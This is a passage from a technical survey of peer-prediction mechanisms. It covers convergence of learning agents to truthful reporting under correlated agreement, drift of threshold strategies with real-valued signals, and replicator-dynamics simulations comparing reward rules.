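Feng and colleagues also assume that both kinds of agreement between the signals are more likely than either kind of disagreement:

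min{P(1,1), P(0,0)} > max{P(1,0), P(0,1)}.

W2a satisfies this condition, since the two kinds of agreement have probabilities of 32.5% and 42.5% and each kind of disagreement has a probability of 12.5%. The two reviewers in the first example do not satisfy it, because they both see an error on only 8% of claims and disagree in each direction on 12%. This pattern is common when errors are rare.

Learning succeeds if it reaches truthful convergence, meaning that, with probability one, there is a round after which both agents always report truthfully or both always flip. This criterion is demanding because it concerns the strategies the agents actually play. An agent whose probability of playing truth approaches 1 still fails if it keeps making occasional exceptions forever. Flipping counts as success because an observer cannot tell it from truthful reporting by the reports alone.

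### Why no regret is not enough

Feng and colleagues calculate an agent's regret after T rounds, its shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, while holding the peer's reports fixed:

regret = maxᵢ Σ rᵢ,ₜ − Σ rₜ,

where rₜ is the reward it received in round t and rᵢ,ₜ the reward strategy i would have brought. A learning algorithm has no regret if the expected value of this quantity grows more slowly than T, so that the loss per round vanishes. Many standard algorithms come with such a guarantee, which makes it a natural assumption about learners.

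Under correlated agreement, the no-regret assumption does not guarantee truthful reporting. Suppose Alice and Bob both always report 1. Each earns 1, the maximum, in the first round. After that, all four strategies earn 0 in every round because neither agent's report ever changes. Both agents therefore have exactly zero regret, even though their reports contain no information.

The first theorem of Feng and colleagues shows that this problem remains under any payment rule based on the reports from the last k rounds, for any fixed k. Under every such rule, there are some no-regret algorithms with which Alice and Bob fail to converge to truthful reporting. Punishing constant reports would not help, because the agents could use a more varied sequence that is equally unrelated to their signals.

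The construction in the revision divides time into blocks of one round, two rounds, three rounds and so on. Before each block, Alice draws a list of imaginary signals, zeros and ones with the same frequencies as her real signals. She picks one of the four strategies, applies it to the imaginary signals, and commits to the resulting reports for the whole block. After the block, she calculates what each strategy would have earned on average with imaginary signals and gives more weight to the better ones. Bob does the same independently.

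Neither agent has regret on average in the long run, because Bob's reports are unrelated to Alice's real signals. Against such reports, honestly reporting a real signal earns the same on average as "honestly" reporting an imaginary one drawn with the same frequencies. Alice learns to choose well among strategies for imaginary signals, so she does about as well as the best fixed strategy for real ones. Some payments depend on reports from two neighbouring blocks, which affects at most k − 1 rounds per block. The blocks have to grow so that these rounds' share of all rounds shrinks to zero. After B blocks, about B²/2 rounds have passed and regret has grown no faster than B to the power 1.5, so the average regret per round also shrinks to zero.

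In the conference version, Feng and colleagues described the agents as colluding on a sequence of reports once they know the mechanism. The block procedure shows that they don't need to agree on anything, because each agent only has to know the payment rule and the frequencies of its own signals. The procedure is contrived, and the theorem does not imply that ordinary no-regret algorithms behave this way. But it does rule out proving that agents converge to truthful reporting by assuming only that they have no regret. No regret doesn't guarantee truthfulness in second-price auctions either. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy there, but if one bidder always bids far too much and a rival always bids nothing, neither has any regret.

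The second theorem is close to a converse. If two algorithms reach truthful convergence under a strongly truthful mechanism that rewards them in every round based on the most recent reports, they have no regret. This is because, once both agents have settled on truth, no fixed strategy beats truth on average, chance fluctuations in the rewards grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and the finite period before they settled becomes negligible. In the revision, Feng and colleagues treat flipping separately and also assume that it is an equilibrium. Without that assumption, two agents could settle on flipping and keep accumulating regret. Correlated agreement satisfies the assumption, so for that reward, having no regret is necessary but not sufficient for truthful convergence.

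Regret guarantees are more informative when learning does not affect the reports. In *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, Liu and Helmbold (2020) study a learner that must decide which experts to trust without ever finding out who was right. The learner scores each expert's predictions against the consensus of the others. Liu and Helmbold identify a condition, "peer calibration", under which these scores can replace the missing feedback. The experts supply the predictions in that problem, whereas in the game between Alice and Bob the learners produce the reports themselves and can end up making them worthless.

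### Learners that follow cumulative rewards

To obtain a positive result, Feng and colleagues restrict the agents to reward-based algorithms. Let Rᵢ be the total reward that strategy i would have earned so far against the peer's actual reports. A reward-based algorithm chooses strategy i in the next round with a probability fᵢ(R₁, R₂, R₃, R₄) that depends only on these four totals. The function f must stay the same in all rounds and satisfy three conditions.

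- Exchanging the totals of two strategies exchanges their probabilities, so the algorithm has no built-in favourite.
- A strategy with a higher total never has a lower probability.
- As a strategy's lead over all the others grows without limit, its probability approaches 1. Feng and colleagues call this full exploitation.

Multiplicative weights with a constant step size η belongs to this family because it chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e^(ηRᵢ). If η is 1 and the totals are 2 for truth, −2 for flipping and 0 for both constant strategies, the agent chooses truth with a probability of 78%, flipping with 1.4%, and each constant strategy with about 10.5%. Follow the leader also belongs to the family. It always chooses the strategy with the highest total and breaks ties at random. Follow the perturbed leader, another member, adds fresh random noise to each total before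 choosing the highest. Under binary correlated agreement, the family also includes discrete versions of the replicator equation if all four strategies start with equal shares.

The conference version described multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader as no-regret algorithms within the family. In the revision, Feng and colleagues refer to "fixed-parameter versions" of them, because the general no-regret guarantees require tuning the step size or the amount of noise. Follow the leader can have substantial regret in other games. The family therefore includes algorithms without a general no-regret guarantee, and it excludes many no-regret algorithms, such as the block procedure.

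The main theorem states that, under the signal assumption, two agents using reward-based algorithms converge to truthful reporting under correlated agreement, even if their algorithms differ. The revised theorem adds a condition that is needed only in the last step of the proof.

### Why constant reports cannot build up a lead

The proof relies on a cancellation in the rewards of constant strategies. An agent that always reports 1 earns S(1, bₜ) − S(1, bₜ₋₁) in round t. When one adds up the rounds, the first term of each round cancels against the second term of the next, and only the two ends of the sum remain:

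R(always 1) = S(1, bₜ) − S(1, b₀).

This is a telescoping sum. Both remaining terms are 0 or 1, so the total stays between −1 and 1 however many rounds the agents play. Since b₀ counts as 0, the total equals Bob's latest report. The total for always reporting 0 is the negative of that report.

The following invented sequence shows the difference between a constant strategy and truth.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
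|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's signal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for always 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total for always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total for truth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that always reports 1 gains a point whenever Bob changes from 0 to 1 and loses it when he changes back, so its total never rises by more than one point. If Alice reports truthfully and her signals are correlated with Bob's reports, she matches his changes more often than not, and her total keeps growing.

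Flipping always earns the negative of what truth earns, so their totals add up to zero and at least one of them is zero or more. Whichever of the two has a non-negative total also does at least as well as both constant strategies. All four strategies earn 1 or −1 when Bob's report changes and zero otherwise, so their totals are always all even or all odd. If a constant strategy has a total of 1, the non-negative total must therefore be odd too, which makes it at least 1.

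### The four steps of the proof

The first step follows from this arithmetic. Truth or flipping always ranks first, possibly tied, so each agent chooses the better of the two with probability at least one quarter in every round. Constant reports can therefore never take over, and these learners never enter the slow region near constant reports, where only 1% of reports are truthful.

Alice's and Bob's totals for truth are enough to describe the state of the game, because the constant totals are bounded and each agent's flipping total mirrors its truth total. Both agents are almost always truthful when both truth totals are large and positive, and both almost always flip when the totals are large and negative. The difficult case is when the signs differ, so that one agent tells the truth and the other flips.

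The second step shows that such a mismatch cannot last. When Alice is truthful and Bob flips, the advantage of truth over flipping in Alice's accounts falls by an average of 4C per round (about 0.49 in W2a), less a small correction for the rounds in which Bob does something else. The proof divides time into windows of 1,000/(4C) rounds, rounded up, plus one (2,042 rounds in W2a). It defines a mismatch by totals so large that neither agent's behaviour can change much within a window. Over each window, Alice's advantage from truth falls by at least 100 on average. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random steps can stray from its expected course, then implies that the probability that the mismatch survives shrinks exponentially with the number of windows. Feng and colleagues compare Alice's advantage to the money of a gambler who loses on average and must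 eventually run low.

The third step concerns the intermediate states that the agents reach after a mismatch. From any such state, a particular sequence of signals and choices can take both agents to large totals of the same sign. First, the agent who is behind catches up through favorable signals. Then both agents choose truth while their signals match and alternate between 0 and 1, so each earns 1 in every round. This sequence has a fixed length and a positive probability, since all combinations of signals are possible and each agent chooses the required strategy with a probability of at least one quarter. The agents keep returning to intermediate states until this sequence occurs or they reach large totals of the same sign in another way.

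In the last step, the agents have large totals of the same sign, and these tend to move further from zero. For example, if both agents are almost always truthful, each expects to gain from being truthful, which makes both still more likely to be truthful. The totals could fall back by chance, but this is less likely the larger they are. If they do, the agents get another attempt, and with probability one some attempt succeeds. From then on, the lead of truth, or of flipping, grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

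The proof gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes, and the theorem does not exclude times longer than any training run. The proof's lower bound on the probability of the lucky streak is the smallest signal probability times 1/16, raised to the power of the streak's maximum length. With the proof's thresholds, this is less than one in 10^50,000 in W2a. Real learners are much faster, because the proof uses the streak only to show that success is possible from every intermediate state. A multiplicative-weights learner with η = 1, for example, already favours truth strongly at a total of 2.

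The steps also appear to work under a weaker signal assumption, and positive correlation may be enough, though Feng and colleagues do not claim this. The drift of 4C is positive whenever the signals are positively correlated, as they are for the two reviewers (C = 0.04). The lucky streak requires only that all four combinations of signals are possible.

### The correction

In the conference version, Feng and colleagues argued that a growing lead and full exploitation together make the agents converge. Full exploitation guarantees only that the probability of choosing the leading strategy approaches 1, but truthful convergence requires the agents to eventually stop choosing any other strategy.

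The difference depends on how quickly the probability of a deviation falls. Suppose an agent deviates from truth with probability 1/t in round t. The expected number of deviations in the first million rounds is about 14, and the deviations never stop, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the expected number over all time is about 1.6, and with probability one the deviations eventually stop.

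The revised theorem therefore requires that when one strategy leads all others by x, the algorithm chooses another strategy with probability at most q(x), where q never increases and has a finite integral from 1 to infinity. The lead grows at least in proportion to time, so these probabilities have a finite sum. The conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that the algorithm chooses other strategies only finitely many times.

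The best-known members of the family satisfy the condition. For multiplicative weights, the probability of deviating from a strategy with a lead of x is at most 3e^(−ηx). In W2a, two truthful agents gain an average lead of about 24 in 100 rounds, and with η = 1 a lead of that size makes the chance of a deviation at most about one in nine billion. Follow the leader never deviates from a strategy that is strictly ahead. Follow the perturbed leader satisfies the condition if its noise has a finite mean, which all bounded noise has, but it can fail the condition if the noise is very heavy-tailed.

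The rest of the proof still holds without the added condition, so with probability one, either both agents' probabilities of choosing truth approach 1 or both agents' probabilities of flipping do. For someone using the reports, this weaker guarantee is nearly as good, because the share of rounds in which either agent deviates from that strategy shrinks to zero.

### The simulations

Feng and colleagues originally reported in their abstract that simulations of several algorithms showed convergence to the truthful strategy. They ran each algorithm 400 times for 800 rounds. They tested two versions of multiplicative weights, follow the leader, follow the perturbed leader with three amounts of noise, and an ε-greedy algorithm, which explores at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the option that looks best. The ε-greedy algorithm lies outside the family because its ε falls over time,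 here so quickly that an agent explores less than twice per run on average.

According to the revision, these simulations do not test the theorem. The conference paper gives probabilities of 0.4 for each kind of agreement and 0.2 for each kind of disagreement, which add up to 1.2. The program actually generated two 0s in 40% of rounds and each of the other three combinations in 20%. Two 1s were therefore no more likely than either kind of disagreement, which violates the signal assumption. The signals were still positively correlated, with a covariance of 0.04.

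The plotted statistic also differed from the one the conference version described. That was the share of runs in which both agents used truth, or both used flipping, from a given round onwards. The plotting code instead checked whether the two agents used the same strategy in the last round, even if that strategy was a constant report, and then counted each agent as converged from the point at which it stopped switching. In round 800, any two agents whose last choices matched counted as converged, and a quarter of pairs choosing among the four strategies at random would match. The way the statistic was computed also meant that the curves could not fall.

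Feng and colleagues ran no new simulations but kept the original figures, which they now present as illustrations of behaviour over a limited time. It is unknown how many of the runs counted as converged had uninformative outcomes. The number may be small, since two truthful agents with these signals would accumulate about 64 points each over 800 rounds, while a constant strategy never accumulates more than 1. The figures show a higher share of converged agents with moderate noise than with large noise, and no further gain when the noise disappears. The statistic is flawed, so this is weak evidence about how much exploration is best.

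### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes full feedback, which means an agent has to know the totals of all four strategies. This assumption is easy to meet in the binary game. If Alice had submitted the other report, her reward would have had the same size and the opposite sign, so an agent that knows its signal, report and reward can work out what every strategy would have earned. A developer training a neural network can calculate the reward for either report, but not the totals for truth and flipping, because the network's signal is an internal state that nobody records.

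Training algorithms also tend to fall outside the family of reward-based rules. Learning rates usually change during training, whereas the family requires a fixed function f. Feng and colleagues leave time-varying rules as an open direction. Q-learning with a weighted average gives old rewards less and less weight, so truth-telling's lead stops growing and the agent continues to explore. An agent using Cross learning with large steps can abandon truth-telling early by chance. This cannot happen under a reward-based rule, because each strategy is credited with what it would have earned whether or not the agent chose it.

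The theorem also requires an unbiased start. All totals are zero before the first round, so the condition that the algorithm has no favourite means it must choose each of the four strategies with probability one quarter. A language model that already reports very few errors does not start with equal probabilities. For multiplicative weights, the argument appears to hold even then, because an agent whose total for truth is not negative still chooses truth at least as often as it did initially. If it initially chose truth 1% of the time, the guaranteed minimum falls from 25% to 1%, and progress may be correspondingly slow.

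An unbiased start also favours neither labelling, so roughly half of all runs should end with both agents flipping, as in the replicator model. The problem is larger with more than two agents. Feng and colleagues extend their result by dividing the agents into pairs, with an extra reference agent if the number is odd, and each pair converges separately. If there are five fixed pairs and each is equally likely to settle on either labelling, the chance that all ten agents end up with the same one is one in sixteen. Otherwise, some pairs report the opposite of what the rest report, even though every pair meets the criterion for truthful convergence.

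The first step of the proof fails if examining a claim reduces an agent's reward. If each examination subtracts c, the totals for truth and flipping after t rounds add up to −2ct instead of zero. With c = 0.05, the sum is −100 after 1,000 rounds, so both strategies can fall far behind the constant ones. Once that has happened to both agents, every further round without informative reports increases the gap, and there is a positive probability that they never return to truth. Full feedback is also harder to justify, because an agent must know its signal to find out what truth would have earned, so it has to examine the claim even in rounds when it intends to submit a constant report.

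Both versions of the paper treat only binary signals and leave larger signal sets as an open problem. Feng and colleagues expect their techniques to extend to signals that depend on those of the previous round, under suitable conditions, but make no such prediction for more than two signals. The telescoping sum does not depend on the number of signals, so constant strategies would remain bounded. However, the opposition between truth and flipping is specific to two signals. Three signals and three possible reports give 27 deterministic strategies. Many of these merge two signals and still earn a positive reward, so an agent can move away from constant reports without moving towards truth.

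## Agents that see more than they can report

The learners in Feng, Yu and Chen's theorem see a 0 or a 1 and report a 0 or a 1. In most of the theory, agents likewise choose their reports from the same set as their signals. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), for example, that set is finite. But a reviewer who reads a proof usually ends up with a degree of suspicion and has to report either "error" or "no error". In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) worked out how different rewards shift the point at which agents switch from one report to the other.

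### Thresholds and their drift

In this model, an agent's signal is a real number x, which we can read as how suspicious a claim looks. Agents use threshold strategies, reporting "error" if x is above a threshold τ and "no error" otherwise. A threshold of +∞ means always reporting "no error", and −∞ means always reporting "error". All agents draw their signals from the same distribution and start with the same threshold, which the payer may have announced. Truthful reporting means following the announced threshold, since neither report can convey the signal itself.

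A threshold equilibrium is a threshold from which no agent gains by departing, whatever its signal, as long as all the others use it. To find these equilibria, it is enough to look at a borderline agent, whose signal is exactly τ. This agent must be indifferent between the two reports, because otherwise agents with slightly higher or slightly lower signals would want to switch. Let G(τ) be the probability, in the borderline agent's view, that the peer's signal is also at or below τ, so that the peer reports "no error". Under output agreement, the borderline agent is indifferent only if

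G(τ) = 1/2.

Conversely, a threshold that satisfies this equation is an equilibrium if agents with higher signals always consider a "no error" report from the peer less likely.

If the announced threshold is not an equilibrium, some agents will abandon it. Frongillo and colleagues assume that in each short interval, a small random fraction of agents switches to the best response τ̂, the threshold that earns the most against the current one. This leads to the rule

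dτ/dt = τ̂ − τ.

The rule treats a population with mixed thresholds as if everyone used the average, which is an approximation.

One can picture the result as a horizontal line of thresholds, with arrows showing the direction of drift. Equilibria are the points without an arrow. An equilibrium is stable if the arrows on both sides point towards it, so that the threshold drifts back after a small displacement, and unstable if they point away from it. Frongillo and colleagues argue that only stable equilibria are realistic, because the payer never knows the distribution of signals exactly and any announced threshold will be slightly off.

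### Output agreement

Their main example uses bell-shaped signals. Agent i sees

Xᵢ = aZ + bZᵢ,

where Z is common to all agents, Zᵢ is the agent's own noise, and both follow the standard normal distribution. The correlation between two agents' signals is ρ = a²/(a² + b²). With a = b = 1, it is one half, so an agent who sees x expects the peer's signal to be x/2 on average.

If the payer announces a threshold of 0, a reviewer with a signal of 0.11 believes there is about a 52% chance that the peer's signal is above 0, and reports "error" as intended. If the payer announces 0.1 instead, the same reviewer expects the peer's signal to be around 0.055 and gives it slightly less than an even chance of exceeding 0.1, so "no error" is the better report. As reviewers just above 0.1 switch, the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13, and reviewers just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch.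 If reviewers knew only which side of 0.1 their signal fell on, truthful reporting would still be an equilibrium under output agreement, because their reports would match about two thirds of the time on either side.

A reviewer is indifferent when x/2 equals the others' threshold, so the best response is τ̂ = 2τ and the rule becomes dτ/dt = τ. The threshold's distance from 0 therefore doubles every 0.69 units of time. Populations whose threshold starts above 0 end with everyone reporting "no error", and those whose threshold starts below 0 end with everyone reporting "error". Only populations that start exactly at the informative equilibrium, τ = 0, stay there, whereas truthful reporting under output agreement had a basin of attraction of reasonable size in the two-signal model.

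The two results are compatible. Frongillo and colleagues also analyse a finite number of ordered, equally likely signals with two possible reports. If the number of signals is even, splitting them at the midpoint between the two reports is a stable equilibrium. If it is odd, the middle signal belongs to neither side, and the population drifts to constant reports unless the signals contain little noise. With a = b = 1 and two signals, a population's reports stay informative if between 37.5% and 62.5% of them are initially "no error". With four signals, the range is about 44% to 56%, and it keeps narrowing as the signals become finer.

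Real-valued signals can also behave like binary ones if they form clusters. When most claims look either clearly sound or clearly wrong, few signals fall near a threshold between the two groups, so few agents have a reason to switch their reports. Frongillo and colleagues find that, under output agreement, a threshold halfway between the peaks is stable when signals come from a mixture of two bell curves with little noise. Constant reporting is usually also stable, so the outcome still depends on the starting threshold.

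### Rewards that correct for chance agreement

Under correlated agreement, the borderline agent compares G(τ) with F(τ), the overall share of "no error" reports, instead of with one half. Suppose the threshold is 1 in the example with a = b = 1. The borderline reviewer sees a 66% probability that the peer will report "no error", and 76% of all reports are "no error". Under output agreement, the reviewer would do better to report "no error", since 66% is more than half. Under correlated agreement, the average reward is 0.66 − 0.76 = −0.10 for "no error" and 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 for "error", so the reviewer reports "error" and the threshold falls.

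The best response to a threshold of τ is about 0.27τ, so thresholds on either side of 0 drift towards it. Constant reporting is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. More generally, Frongillo and colleagues show that if extreme signals shift an agent's beliefs about the peer in the expected direction, at least one finite threshold is stable and constant reporting is not. For instance, an agent with a very high signal must think the peer is more likely than average to have an even higher one.

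Correlated agreement prevents the slide into constant reports, but the payer can no longer choose the threshold. In the bell-shaped example, the only stable threshold is 0, at which reviewers report an error in half of all claims. A payer who wanted them to flag only the most suspicious 20% would announce a threshold of about 1.19, but the share of flagged claims would then rise towards 50%. The strong truthfulness that Shnayder and colleagues attribute to the reward for binary signals still holds for agents who know only whether a claim lies above or below 1.19. A reviewer who sees 1.2 also knows that the claim is barely above the threshold, and can earn more by misreporting.

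When the signals are skewed, the stable threshold need not split the claims in half. If many claims look harmless and a long tail looks increasingly suspicious, Frongillo and colleagues expect the threshold to lie above the median, so that fewer than half the reports are "error". If the signals form three well-separated clusters, there are two stable thresholds, one in each gap. The payer can then choose between them, but only because the signals are distributed this way.

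If agents are limited to threshold strategies, the determinant reward has the same best response as correlated agreement, so its thresholds drift in the same way. But if agents can read a whole batch before answering, following the threshold may no longer be an equilibrium, although it would be one if there were only two possible signals. For example, suppose a reviewer with a threshold of 0 sees signals of 10, −10, −10 and −1 on four claims. Following the threshold means reporting "error" on the first claim and "no error" on the other three. The reports in the second block (the last two claims) are then identical, so its determinant and the reward are both zero. If the reviewer instead reports "error" on the last claim, the reward is 1 if the peer also reports "error" there, and there is almost no risk of a negative reward. This raises the expected reward from 0 to roughly 0.3.

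Frongillo and colleagues also study the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Witkowski and Parkes proposed in 2012. Each agent submits a report and a forecast of the probability that another agent will report "error". To reward the first agent's report, the payer takes a second agent's forecast and raises it by a fixed amount if the first agent reported "error" or lowers it if the first agent reported "no error". The payer then uses a proper scoring rule to score the adjusted forecast against a third agent's report. The first agent therefore expects a higher reward for reporting "error" if it thinks the second agent's forecast is too low. At a threshold of 1, the borderline reviewer gives "no error" a probability of 66% but expects the second agent's forecast for "no error" to average 71%, so it reports "error". The best response is about 0.38τ, so the threshold again drifts to 0, but more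 slowly than under correlated agreement.

The following table shows the share of "error" reports over time when the starting threshold is 0.5 and a = b = 1.

| Reward | Start | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 36% | 17% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Correlated agreement and determinant reward | 36% | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 36% | 42% | 46% | 48% |

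More accurate signals slow the drift without changing its direction. Lowering b from 1 to 1/3 raises the correlation between signals to 0.9. Under output agreement, the threshold then moves away from 0 at 11% of its distance per unit of time instead of 100%. Under correlated agreement, it approaches 0 at 37% instead of 73%. Frongillo and colleagues suggest that agents who put in little effort are the most likely to shift the threshold, because agents with accurate signals have more reason to keep to it.

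### Asking for finer reports and merging them

Frongillo and colleagues propose a report-mapping framework to give the payer some choice. Agents choose from a longer list of reports, and the payer rewards these using the general version of correlated agreement. The payer then merges the reports into "error" and "no error". Because the reward depends only on the original reports, merging them does not affect the agents' incentives.

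Reviewers might choose between "sound", "probably sound", "probably wrong" and "wrong", in which case they need three thresholds to divide their signals into four ranges. The payer must also decide which pairs of reports count as agreement. Shnayder and colleagues derive this from the correlations between signals, but here the correlations depend on the thresholds agents currently use, so the payer fixes the agreeing pairs in advance.

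One option is to count only identical reports as agreement. This works only if signals are precise enough. Frongillo and colleagues measure precision as 1/b², with a = 1. With three reports, agents stop using the middle one when precision is below 1.5, leaving a single threshold at 0. Above 1.5, a stable pair of thresholds appears, one on each side of 0, and moves out to about −0.5 and 0.5 as precision increases. Four reports require a precision of at least 4. Even then, agents can settle into other stable outcomes where they abandon one or more of the reports, so the payer has to announce thresholds reasonably close to the intended equilibrium.

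The other option is to count neighbouring reports as agreement too, so that "probably wrong" agrees with everything except "sound". With three reports, this fails because the middle one would agree with all the others, so it would always earn 1 − 1 = 0 and agents would stop using it. With four reports, it works even for noisy signals. When a = b = 1, the agents converge to thresholds of about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. They call about 30% of claims "wrong", 20% "probably wrong", 20% "probably sound" and 30% "sound". The payer can count only "wrong" as an error, which gives 30% errors, or also count one or both of the "probably" categories, which gives 50% or 70%.

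The payer still cannot place a threshold freely. In this example, no way of merging the four reports gives 20% errors. A longer list of reports would offer more options, and calculations with up to eight reports again give one stable set of thresholds. But at very low precision the outermost thresholds move towards infinity, and at precisions above about 100 neighbouring thresholds start to coincide. These results come from numerical calculations that assume signals with a bell-shaped distribution. Frongillo and colleagues did not test the framework with people or learning algorithms.

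### From the drift rule to actual learners

The direction of drift should carry over to many learners that improve by small steps. If an agent shifts its own threshold slightly while all others stay at τ, its expected reward changes at the rate

f(τ)(2G(τ) − 1)

under output agreement, where f is the probability density of signals. The corresponding slope under correlated agreement is 2f(τ)(G(τ) − F(τ)). In the bell-shaped example, these slopes have the same sign as the drift, so a learner that follows the slope moves the same way.

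A learner that follows the slope of the reward can move at a very different speed from the drift rule. Under correlated agreement, the drift rule moves a threshold of 4 back towards 0 four times as fast as a threshold of 1, because the best response is further away. But only about 0.2% of signals exceed a threshold of 4, and the slope there is about 90 times smaller than at 1. The learner would therefore barely move at first, as in the slow escape from constant reports in the two-signal model. The factor f(τ) also slows the last part of the move to constant reports under output agreement.

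The model also leaves out flipping, since every agent reports "error" above its threshold and "no error" below it. It does not track individual agents with different thresholds either, so it cannot show whether two learners that start with different thresholds would settle on the same one.

Reviewers also see features of a claim that a single number leaves out. Suppose two reviewers report "error" whenever a claim's first word begins with a letter from A to M, and half the claims meet this condition. Their reports always match on the same claim and match half the time on different claims, so each reviewer earns 0.5 under correlated agreement. Honest reviewers at the stable threshold of 0 earn only about 0.17 when a = b = 1. Frongillo and colleagues think it is probably impossible to rule out such behaviour completely. They add that even well-meaning agents may let a task's category or apparent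 difficulty affect how they turn their impressions into a signal.

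## Simulated populations and people in repeated play

The calculations so far followed a few strategies at a time in settings chosen for convenience. In 2016, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes ran the replicator equation with seven rewards and more than a hundred signal distributions, and measured how often a learning population ends up truthful. In 2014, two research groups tested peer prediction on paid online workers and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

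### Seven rewards in small worlds

Three of the seven rewards use reports on a single task. They are output agreement, the scoring-rule method with a logarithmic rule, and a design that Jurca and Faltings published in 2009 to remove constant equilibria from binary questions. The other four compare reports across tasks:

- binary correlated agreement
- plain matching, its direct extension to more than two signals
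- the general version of correlated agreement
- the logarithmic peer truth serum of Radanovic and Faltings, which pays log(share of peers on this task who gave the same report ÷ share of the whole population who gave it)

W2a, the world used in the earlier calculations, was one of four that Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes chose by hand to show how the rewards behave. Another, W2b, has weaker signals that are biased towards 1. Agents see a 1 on 60% of type-0 tasks and on 90% of type-1 tasks, so even an agent who sees a 0 thinks the peer probably saw a 1. In W2b, truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the scoring-rule method but not of output agreement. Its basin of attraction under the scoring-rule method is small. By hand calculation from the payoffs, truthful agents must make up more than 82% of the population to outgrow agents who always report 1, and more than 93% to outgrow agents who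 always report 0.

The Jurca–Faltings design compares each report with those of three peers on the same task. A report of 1 earns β if exactly two of the peers reported 1, and a small amount ε if none did. A report of 0 earns α if exactly one peer reported 1, and ε if all three did. All other combinations earn nothing. If everyone gives the same report, any agent can gain ε by switching, so unanimous reporting is not an equilibrium. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes nevertheless found attractors very close to unanimous reporting.

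A short calculation shows why. Suppose a small share δ of reports are 0, whatever the signals. A report of 1 then earns about 3δβ, which is roughly β times the chance that exactly one of three peers reports 0, while a report of 0 earns about ε. The share of 0 reports therefore grows when δ is below ε/(3β) and shrinks when δ is above it. If ε is a tenth of β, the population settles with about 97% of reports at 1 and 3% at 0. Truthful agents earn slightly less there than constant ones, because they tend to report 0 when other truthful agents do too, which is when a report of 1 earns more. Jurca and Faltings proved their guarantee only for equilibria in pure strategies, so it does not rule out this outcome.

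Under binary correlated agreement, populations converged to truthful reporting from every starting point in any binary world with correlated signals, as the earlier arithmetic suggests. The logarithmic peer truth serum did equally well only with an unlimited number of peers per task. With 3, 8 or 16 peers, constant reporting became attractive once enough of the population had adopted it.

A small number of peers gives a poor estimate of how common a rare report is. Suppose 5% of agents in W2a are truthful and the rest always report 1. When a truthful agent sees and reports a 0, there is about a 90% chance that none of three peers also reports 0, and about a 57% chance that none of sixteen does. The logarithm of a zero share is minus infinity, so a practical version has to cap the loss, but the report still scores badly. With unlimited peers, the few other 0s would always show up, and the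 agent's score would be positive on average.

Plain matching failed in the three-signal world W3b, where agents often confuse 0 with 1 but rarely confuse either with 2. Under plain matching, two truthful agents earn about 0.179 per shared task, while two agents who merge 0 and 1 by reporting 0 for both earn about 0.235. In a mixture of these two strategies, the truthful share grows only if it starts above 95%. Accordingly, the simulated populations moved to merged reports from almost every starting mix. Under general correlated agreement, they became truthful from a wide range of starting mixes, including one with eight strategies and only a small truthful share.

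### Worlds fitted to students' grades

For a more realistic test, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes used the peer assessments from 17 online courses described earlier. For each of the 104 questions, they estimated how common each level of quality was and how likely graders were to give each grade at that level. Nine questions had two possible grades, 67 had three, 25 had four and three had five. They then drew 100 random starting mixtures for each combination of question and reward, and counted how many led to truthful reporting.

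For a three-grade question, the strategies were reporting truthfully, always giving the same grade (one strategy for each grade), merging the lower two grades, merging the upper two, and grading one step too high or one step too low. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes left out the Jurca–Faltings design because it works only for binary questions.

Truthful reporting had the most robust basins of attraction under general correlated agreement and the logarithmic peer truth serum with unlimited peers. The basins under plain matching varied widely because many of the fitted worlds had overlapping grades. The serum did less well with three peers, a realistic number for courses in which three to five students grade each piece of work. The disadvantage of using three peers was probably larger than it appeared, because Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes ran these slow simulations with fewer rival strategies.

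### What the large basins depend on

The simulations left out every strategy that merely relabels the signals, including flipping. Truth-telling had the full basin of attraction in binary worlds, but flipping would take half of it if it were included. With three grades, there are six possible labellings. If agents could choose among all 27 deterministic strategies in a world where correlated agreement rewards only identical reports, at most a sixth of random starts could lead to truth-telling, because each of the other five labellings would have an equally large basin. The results are therefore better evidence that learners escape uninformative reports than that they settle on the right labels.

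Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes also subtracted a tiny penalty from the payoff of every strategy that uses the signal without being truthful, so that truth would win ties. The penalty decides the result in W3b, where general correlated agreement treats reports of 0 and 1 identically, so truth and merging earn the same in every population. Without the penalty, the ratio of truthful to merging agents would never change. A population that started with equal numbers of each would end with equal numbers, and the payer would lose part of the distinction between 0 and 1. The penalty has no effect in binary worlds without flipping, where truth is the only strategy that uses the signal.

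The fitted worlds describe the grades students submitted, because nobody recorded what the students thought. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes note that students can and do submit minimal feedback without much thought. If some students graded carelessly and independently, the fitted signals are more weakly correlated than careful opinions would be. Weaker correlation would shrink the basins of the single-task rewards, but correlated agreement needs only a positive correlation in binary worlds, so the comparison may exaggerate correlated agreement's lead. If students instead relied on a shared shortcut such as essay length, the simulation would treat reports of that shortcut as truthful. The simulation also always gives the payer the correct list of which grades are positively correlated, because the same fitted model supplies both the signals and the rule.

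The replicator equation leaves out sampling noise, which would matter even if all peers were truthful. In W2b, a truthful agent among truthful peers earns 0.045 more per shared task than a constant reporter. The standard error of the average reward falls to 0.045 only after roughly 110 shared tasks, even if the penalty term is averaged over many tasks.

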